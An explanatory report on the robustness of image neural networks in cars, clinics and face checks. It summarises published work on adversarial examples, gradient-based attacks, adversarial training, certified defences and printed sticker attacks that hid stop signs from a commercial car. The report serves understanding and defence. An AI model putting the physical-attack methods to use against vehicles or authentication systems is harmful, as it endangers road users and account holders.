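# Robustness and fairness of deep neural networks in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and face authentication

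## How neural networks are used in cars, clinics and face checks

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns a long list of numbers into a short one through many layers of simple arithmetic. Given an image, it usually outputs a judgement about what the image shows. Self-driving cars use such networks to find pedestrians and read signs, hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, and phones and banks use them to check that a face belongs to the account holder. In each use, a change to the input, called a perturbation, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The change might come from a sticker, glare or a different scanner. Robustness is the degree to which a network's answers stay correct under perturbations of a stated kind. Fairness concerns how errors are distributed across groups of people, for instance whether a system is wrong more often for women than for men.

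### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photo 224 pixels wide and 224 high holds 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one score per possible answer. Training starts with random weights and, over many labelled images, adjusts them in whichever direction lowers the error.

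Suppose a sign classifier gives scores of 2.0 to "stop", 1.0 to "yield" and 0.1 to "speed limit". A standard last step, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier then picks the highest, "stop". These figures add up to one, as probabilities do, but the softmax doesn't guarantee that the network is right in 66% of such cases.

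### The car

In a conventional self-driving car, the network's output goes through several steps before it affects the brakes. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual software as sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception consists of detection (what is there, and where), tracking (which objects are the same ones seen a moment ago) and prediction (where each object will go next). Planning picks a path. Control then converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

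A detector can miss a real object or report a phantom, an object that isn't there. A missed pedestrian may lead to a collision, and a phantom may make the car brake hard on an open road with traffic close behind. Stratil and colleagues point out that detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction. But many trackers also extrapolate each object's path from its earlier motion, so the car can still account for a pedestrian the detector misses in a single camera frame. A miss that lasts a full second is more dangerous, because at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres in that time.

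A detector's test score does not reliably show how dangerous its errors are. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the metrics used to tune perception may be only weakly related to planning. A plain count of missed objects, for example, gives a parked car across the junction the same weight as a child at the kerb.

Many cars also carry overlapping sensors. Waymo, a robotaxi company, writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that lidar, a laser rangefinder, captures precise 3D shape; radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust; and cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. If a perturbation stops the camera from recognising a truck, the lidar may still detect it. But only the camera can read a speed limit sign, so the other sensors cannot correct an error caused by a sticker on it,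 though a stored map may provide a separate record of the limit.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the steps from camera input to the controls with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Such designs, which the industry calls end-to-end, don't have to produce an explicit list of objects. Stratil and colleagues note that this makes them harder to explain and validate. Without one, a tester can't count missed pedestrians and can judge only the path the car chose.

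Waymo's network passes learned signals between its parts but also outputs objects and road layout, and a separate layer then checks each proposed path, according to the company's own description in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The description doesn't include figures for how often the checking layer intervenes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the popular contrast between the two firms is greatly exaggerated.

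### The clinic

A diagnostic network is part of a simpler chain, in which a scanner produces an image, the network scores it and a clinician decides what to do. Depending on the product, the software may outline a suspicious region, move urgent-looking scans to the top of the queue or offer a second reading. It can miss disease, which can delay treatment, or raise a false alarm, which can send a healthy person for more scans or a biopsy. How many of these errors the clinician catches depends on how the clinic works. A radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the score has a fair chance of noticing a miss, but nobody has that chance if the software clears scans without human review.

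Somebody has to choose the score at which the software raises an alarm. In an invented example of ten scans, the four from patients with the disease score 0.92, 0.81, 0.58 and 0.35, and the six from healthy people score 0.66, 0.44, 0.25, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05.

| Alarm at or above | Missed disease (of 4) | False alarms (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because one healthy patient scores higher than two of the sick ones. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind for the other. Reducing both at once requires a network that separates the two groups' scores more cleanly.

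The number of false alarms for each case found depends on how common the disease is. If 10 people in 1,000 have it, a network that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy will raise about 59 alarms, of which 50 are false. That may be acceptable when the follow-up is a second look at the image, and too many when it is surgery.

The table also gives a first idea of where perturbations do their damage. With the alarm at 0.5, the patient at 0.58 goes from found to missed if something about the image lowers the score by 0.09. For the patient at 0.92 the score would have to fall by more than 0.4. (Distance in score is not the same as distance in pixels, and a very small change to an image can sometimes move a score a long way.)

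### The face check

Face authentication checks whether the person at the camera is the person who enrolled. At each login, the software finds the face in the picture, looks for signs of a photo or mask, and runs the face through a neural network. The network outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, rather than a label. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people further apart. The software compares the new embedding with the one stored at enrolment and accepts the login if their similarity is above a threshold.

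Suppose each face is represented by only two numbers. The stored face is (0.6, 0.8), and today's image of the owner gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger whose face gives (1, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the phone unlocks for the owner but not for the stranger. In bad light, however, the owner's image might give (0.96, 0.28), which scores 0.80, and the phone stays locked.

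That last error is a false non-match, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that the system rejects. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts. The threshold ties them together here too: as it rises, false matches fall towards zero and false non-matches climb towards 100%, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) lays out. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the best-known tests of face recognition software.)

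False matches and false non-matches have different consequences. Patrick Grother of NIST, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), described a phone's failure to recognise its owner as an inconvenience, since the owner can try again, while a higher false match rate makes the phone less secure. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are likewise stricter about false matches. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. A system can meet both targets while rejecting its rightful user almost 500 times as often as it accepts a random stranger.

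Police use similar networks for identification, which compares a face with everyone on a list (one-to-many) rather than with the single record a person claims as their own (one-to-one authentication). Each name on the list is another opportunity for a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a passer-by who is not on a 10,000-face watchlist would have about a 63% chance of matching someone on it, if the comparisons were independent. Police systems therefore need far stricter thresholds. Computer Weekly reported that, in tests at the recommended setting, a police system made by the Japanese firm NEC falsely matched 1 person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and 1 in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates equal one false match per 60 million comparisons.

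A face search can have a low false match rate and still not be useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's rail network scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

British police also search old images after a crime. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review the results. Setting the threshold for these searches involves the same trade-off as in the ten-scan table. In autumn 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold because the software was producing more wrong matches for some demographic groups. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use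 biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The drop includes both wrong matches that the higher threshold removed and correct ones that it lost, so it does not show how many real suspects the stricter setting would have missed.

European law also separates the two jobs, but in a slightly different way. The EU's AI Act defines biometric verification as one-to-one and includes authentication in it (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Remote biometric identification, in the European Commission's *Recital 17*, means comparing people with a reference database without their active involvement. Unlocking a smartphone falls outside that definition. According to guidance from the European Commission, a stadium gate camera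 that checks each arrival against a blacklist also falls outside it, because people actively step in front of the camera. The gate still runs a one-to-many search, which has more chances of a false match than a one-to-one check.

### Accidents, attacks and unfamiliar data

Fog on a lens and a sticker on a sign can cause the same wrong answer, but they call for different tests. Fog is a natural perturbation, meaning that nobody chose it to fool the network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, to make the network answer wrongly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the probability that a network still gives the correct label y for an image x when its input is x + Δ, where Δ is a perturbation no larger than a limit ε.

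The definition does not specify how Δ is chosen. If Δ is random noise, the result measures performance under ordinary bad conditions. The same network can score far lower if an opponent searches for the worst Δ within the limit ε. Heavy fog can fall outside any small ε because it changes nearly every pixel by a large amount.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car company expands from Phoenix to a city with snow. Each image may look undamaged even though the inputs as a whole differ from the training data.

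Natural perturbations and distribution shift are mainly matters of safety, which concerns unintended harm, while attacks are a matter of security, which concerns deliberate harm. Good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other. For example, NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 false matches applies to impostors who simply show their own face, and the guidelines state that the rate does not account for active impersonation. Researchers also separate the two, and NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes ordinary inaccuracy from its scope.

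Any claim about security needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate which change to the input will move the score most. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers study the case because it shows how the system performs against the strongest attacker. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Even so, NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

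An attacker who cannot query the target may still be able to carry out a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute network for the same task, uses white-box access to it to create adversarial examples, and tries them on the real system. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

An attacker's control over the input differs greatly between the three uses. Someone at the roadside can alter a sign but cannot control the distance, angle or light in which a car's camera will record it. To change the pixels of a stored scan, an attacker needs access to the hospital's computers or to the scan on its way there. An impostor at a face check stands in front of the camera, chooses the lighting and the mask, and can usually try more than once.

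## Why a tiny change can flip a network's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too little for a person to notice. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. The search worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. One of these networks, AlexNet, a leading photo classifier at the time, labelled a series of altered photos of other things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 photos was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

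Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one digit classifier also fooled a second one, with smaller layers, about 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did.

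### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums, whereas early explanations had blamed the extreme complexity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as lying in rare pockets among the possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit.

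In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If one input rises by a small amount ε, the score changes by ε times that input's weight. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε raises the score by ε × m × n. A 224-by-224 colour photo has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have average size 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, a single brightness step, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9.

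If each change instead has a random sign, about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of n, which is 388 here, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.01 ÷ 255 = 0.015. The attacker's changes therefore move the score 388 times as far as random ones typically do, and this ratio increases with the number of pixels.

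In the example of the ten invented scans, one patient with the disease scored 0.92. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) is a common way to turn a sum s into a score between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.92 when the sum is about 2.44. Subtracting 5.9 from that sum lowers the score to 0.03, below every alarm threshold in the example. Random changes of the same size would leave the score at 0.92.

Although a real network is not a weighted sum, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If a deep network is close enough to linear, one step in the right direction should be enough to fool it. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether raising each pixel's value would increase the error, then shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that does. A network misclassified 89.4% of the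 handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step was large, a quarter of the full brightness range, but people could still read the digits. Moving further in the same direction kept producing wrong answers over a broad region, which counts against the idea that these errors occur only in rare pockets.

Some evidence also counts against the linear account. A network built from common components divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region it is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The literal claim that the network is linear all the way from the original image to the altered one is therefore false. A weaker claim survives,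 because the score can still rise steadily enough across many regions for small changes to add up.

A recent proof supports the part of the argument about the number of inputs. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that typical inputs usually have an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is how many numbers the input contains and ‖x‖ is its length as a vector. One step along the gradient is enough to reach it. For a 224-by-224 colour photo, 1/√d is about a quarter of one per cent, although the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth components. The result shows that a network can be fragile before training, but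 it does not cover how training changes that fragility.

### How far away the wrong answer is

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's answer switches from one class to another. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that takes it there. For a two-class weighted sum, this distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the list of weights, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. In the example above, 150,528 weights of size 0.01 have a length of 3.88. An image with a score of 2 is about 0.52 from the boundary, and the smallest change that takes it there alters each pixel value by only a third of a brightness step.

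No formula gives the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, because the boundary bends in ways nobody can write down. A successful attack puts an upper limit on that distance, since the boundary can be no further away than the adversarial example. If an attack fails, the boundary may still lie within the range it searched, because a better search might have succeeded.

Any distance also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Researchers most often limit the largest change to any single pixel value, a measure written ℓ∞. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can alter every value in the image by up to eight brightness steps. The other usual measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel value, 80 to each of ten, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand (Cohen, Rosenfeld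 and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

The two measures can give very different sizes for the same change. Changing all 150,528 values in a stored image by one step each is the smallest possible ℓ∞ change, but its total length is 1.52. A sticker on a road sign exceeds any small ℓ∞ limit because it changes a few pixels completely. Tilting the picture by a few degrees can exceed both limits without hiding anything from a human viewer. Researchers use these limits largely because they are easy to compute with, and a good score under one of them is little evidence that a network can resist changes that have to survive in the physical world.

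Attackers search for a harmful change within a limit by adapting the method used to train the network. Training measures the network's error with a number called the loss and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attack holds the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient changes as the pixels change, so stronger attacks use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step leaves it.

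Such a search could in principle get stuck far from the most damaging change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. That makes projected gradient descent a fair measure of what gradient-based attacks can achieve, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

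### Features that predict the label but break easily

The linear argument explains how small changes add up to a large one, but it has to assume that two networks learn similar weights to explain why the direction that fools one so often fools the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to real patterns in the data that predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse.

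Their definition uses two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and a feature f is any number one can calculate from an image. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose a useful feature averages 0.3 in the direction of the correct label, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. Under attack, its average becomes −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from relying on features like this one.

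In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, so that an existing network gave it a different, chosen label. They then recorded that label as the true one, so a photo that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photos with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original set. The alterations must therefore have contained something that distinguishes cats from dogs in normal photos.

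One objection is that some ordinary, visible features may have leaked into the alterations. A second version of the experiment largely addresses this. Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong label, instead of choosing the new labels at random, so that anything the new network learned from visible features would mislead it on the test. Its accuracy was still 43.7%. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed wrong labels. The second result is lower than the original 43.7% but still well above chance.

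This account also explains why transfer attacks work, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that transferred examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the altered images.

Some adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one network rather than a fragile feature in the data. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked how much each attack also changed the copies' outputs. An attack that exploits a fragile feature should affect the copies too, so one that barely affects them suggests a blind spot in the original network. About 40% of successful attacks barely affected the copies when changes were limited to 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest attacks therefore often exploit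 accidents of a single network, while the larger attacks normally used in tests mostly exploit patterns that several networks share.

Researchers agree less on what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether such features are useful beyond the task that produced them. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

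A newer explanation is based on how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once, but the features must then overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. Raising each of those by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, applied to features inside the network.

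Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained miniature networks of this kind. They found that more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built a toy dataset of 30 strong and 70 weak features, and found that training against attacks made the network drop exactly the weak ones. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the result is what one would expect, because the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

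Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation is widely accepted, but the ones above conflict less than their titles suggest. Daniely and Mehalel's random networks are vulnerable even though they have learned no features, so a large number of inputs can be enough to make a network vulnerable. But that does not explain why a network trained on "mislabelled" dogs recognises real cats. The features account is the best available explanation for that result.

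### Training on the worst case

If ordinary training has no reason to avoid fragile features, one remedy is to give it one. Adversarial training changes each training image in the most damaging way that a search can find within a set limit, then adjusts the weights to get the altered image right. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E [ max over Δ in S of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, S is the set of permitted changes Δ, and E means the average over images x with labels y. The inner "max" is the attacker's search and the outer "min" is training. In practice, the training program attacks a batch of images, updates the weights, then attacks the next batch using the new weights. The search before each update considerably increases the computation needed for training. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network has to be larger,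 because a boundary that stays some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates them.

Adding random noise to the training images is a poor substitute for training on attacks. In the 2014 digit experiments, training on one-step attacks cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it between 86% and 90%.

Adversarial training works best against attacks near the size limit used in training. Crawford and colleagues compared two copies of the same network design on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Under an attack of 8/255, the ordinary copy got 0.7% of answers right and the adversarially trained copy got 61.6%. At 16/255, the adversarially trained copy's accuracy fell to 14.2%. It was also less accurate than the ordinary copy on unaltered photos, at 87.8% against 94.1%.

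RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 RobustBench networks with ordinarily trained ones. The first two columns of figures below describe the most robust network in each category. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all the robust networks in the category, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

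| Benchmark and permitted change | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered images | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

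CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photos, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. These scores were still the best on the leaderboard in July 2026, although its newest entry dates from 2024. Scores have improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet an attacker limited to four brightness steps can still make the best network wrong on 38% of images. The scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack than AutoAttack could only lower them.

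The figures for lost accuracy are rougher. About half of Bunzel's comparisons used an ordinary network of a similar design, because nobody had published a score for an ordinary network of the same design. Every ImageNet comparison used the same design for both networks, so the 8.5-point loss there is the most reliable figure. Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network of any design gives a larger gap, 17.9 points on ImageNet, but that gap also includes the effect of differences in design.

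The fragile-features account predicts some loss of accuracy, since a network that ignores predictive features gives up information. But the loss isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds only the fragile solution. The loss can also be larger for some groups than for others, which an average doesn't show.

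### Proving that nearby images get the same answer

Adversarial training does not rule out adversarial examples that a better search would find. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Some do this by calculating, layer by layer, the full range of values that a perturbed input could produce, which takes so much time and memory that it is hard to apply to large networks.

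Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs them all through the network and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the familiar bell curve, with a spread of σ for each pixel value. Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority answer cannot change as long as the total length of the perturbation is below

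R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that a probability of one half becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With only two classes, the formula reduces to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). For noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

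The proof considers the worst network consistent with the answers observed on the noisy copies. That network has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. As the attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and a growing share crosses the boundary. In the example, a change of length 0.29 could lower the top answer's share from 99% to 88%, but no further. At 0.58 the share could fall to 50%, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

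Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower value. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62 at the same noise level. More noise allows larger radii but also destroys detail. In the 2019 ImageNet tests, noise of 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, with 49% of images both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. At noise of 1.0, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were both correct and certified to a radius of 3.0.

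A radius of 0.58 also allows only a small change when it is spread across a whole photo. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour photo by one brightness step produces a change of length 1.52, well outside the guarantee. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers only changes of up to about 0.4 of a step. The answer may well stay the same under larger changes, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

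### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate guarantees that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. A classifier that ignored the image and gave the same answer 75% of the time would be useless, yet smoothing with noise of 0.25 would certify every image to a radius of about 0.17. More realistically, an attacker may have altered an image before it reached the system. If the altered image lies far enough inside the wrong class, it also gets a certificate, and the user has no way to tell it from an unaltered image.

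A certificate for changes up to a certain total length may not cover a rotation or an attack measured in another way. The radius can even help an attacker, because it shows which changes are too small to be worth trying, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They worry most that the word "guarantee" may persuade a hospital or a bank that it needs no other protection.

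Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection has value, but answer that the benefit can disappear if people overestimate the protection and neglect other safeguards. They give no example of this happening, so that part of their argument is a prediction about how users will behave. Another objection to their argument is that certification is currently a research tool for specialists, who know its limits, and that usability can come later.

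The objection about wrong answers is strongest when the system is in use, because nobody then knows the true label. It applies much less to certified accuracy on a labelled test set, which counts only images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. If 49% of test images pass at a radius of 0.5, no attacker can make the system misclassify those images by changing them within that limit, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. A developer can rely on that figure when the images in use resemble the test images and real attackers keep to the limit, which someone putting a sticker on a road sign need not do.

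## Stickers and patches against self-driving cars

An adversarial example endangers road users only if it changes how a car drives. To get from a sticker to a crash, the argument needs four premises:

- The change still works after printing, and from the distances and angles at which a car sees it.
- It works on a model whose internals the attacker does not know.
- The error lasts through the car's later processing and affects the driving.
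- Somebody has a reason to do this rather than something simpler.

Printed patterns can clearly fool neural networks. It is much less certain that they fool the ones in cars people can buy, that such mistakes change how the car drives, or that anyone wants to try such an attack.

### From the screen to the street

An attack that shifts every pixel by a step or two would not work on a real sign. The changes are too faint for a camera to record reliably, printers can't reproduce every colour, and an attacker can alter the sign but not its background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* around these limits. It searches for a single pattern that makes the network misclassify a sign across many photos, which the team took from different distances and angles and then varied digitally. The search confines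 the pattern to the sign's surface and avoids colours that a printer would get wrong. The resulting pattern is plainly visible, so the team made it look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

Stickers in an abstract pattern on a stop sign made a classifier of US signs label it "speed limit 45", the intended wrong answer, at all 15 camera positions tested, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. Stickers shaped like the words LOVE and HATE succeeded at 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were at ten feet or closer. In a second test, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. With the abstract stickers, the classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, although it had classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. Another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified a stickered sign in 87.5% of frames.

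These tests strongly favored the attacker. The team knew the classifiers' weights, cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it, and used no driving software.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that labelling cropped images of signs is a poor model of what a car does. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and resized, and careful cropping removes this variation. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photos and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as normal ones.

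The objection held for only a few months. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images partly at random, their stickers still produced the intended label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the other. Imprecise bounding boxes therefore weaken the attack but don't stop it. By the end of 2017 they had extended the method to the YOLO detector, and Lu, Sibai and a co-author had also made physical stop signs that fooled detectors.

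Later attacks target more than signs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on the chest, filmed by a phone inside a car. A research detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but missed the person completely when an attack pattern was printed on it. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

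A pattern that works in one place may fail in another. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four end-to-end planners, using recorded drives. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a random texture had no consistent effect. When a single patch had to work across many drives, one planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. The same planner did much worse when the attack changed its camera images directly, so the small drop reflects a weaker attack rather than general robustness.

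### Trying the attacks on commercial cars

Outsiders usually can't inspect the network in a commercial car, so the realistic threat is an attack developed on a public model and transferred to the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found only two earlier studies that had tried sign stickers or posters on a commercial vehicle. One used a single Tesla model and the other a single unnamed car, and both tried each attack only once.

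Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 cars from best-selling brands in the US. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates, four of which they tested: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the car: the extension of the stop-sign stickers to detectors (2018), one by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and one by Jia and colleagues (2022). For each attack, they designed one sticker on each of two public detectors, which gave six stickers for each type of sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five functions to attack and 30 combinations of sticker and function.

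The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. The last column below comes from a separate test of whether the car keeps a sign in memory after it can no longer detect it.

| Car and function | Stickers that hid the sign | Car remembers signs |
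| --- | --- | --- |
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, so stickers from the academic literature can reliably disable one function of one popular car. Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer. They don't know why that function is so weak but speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms.

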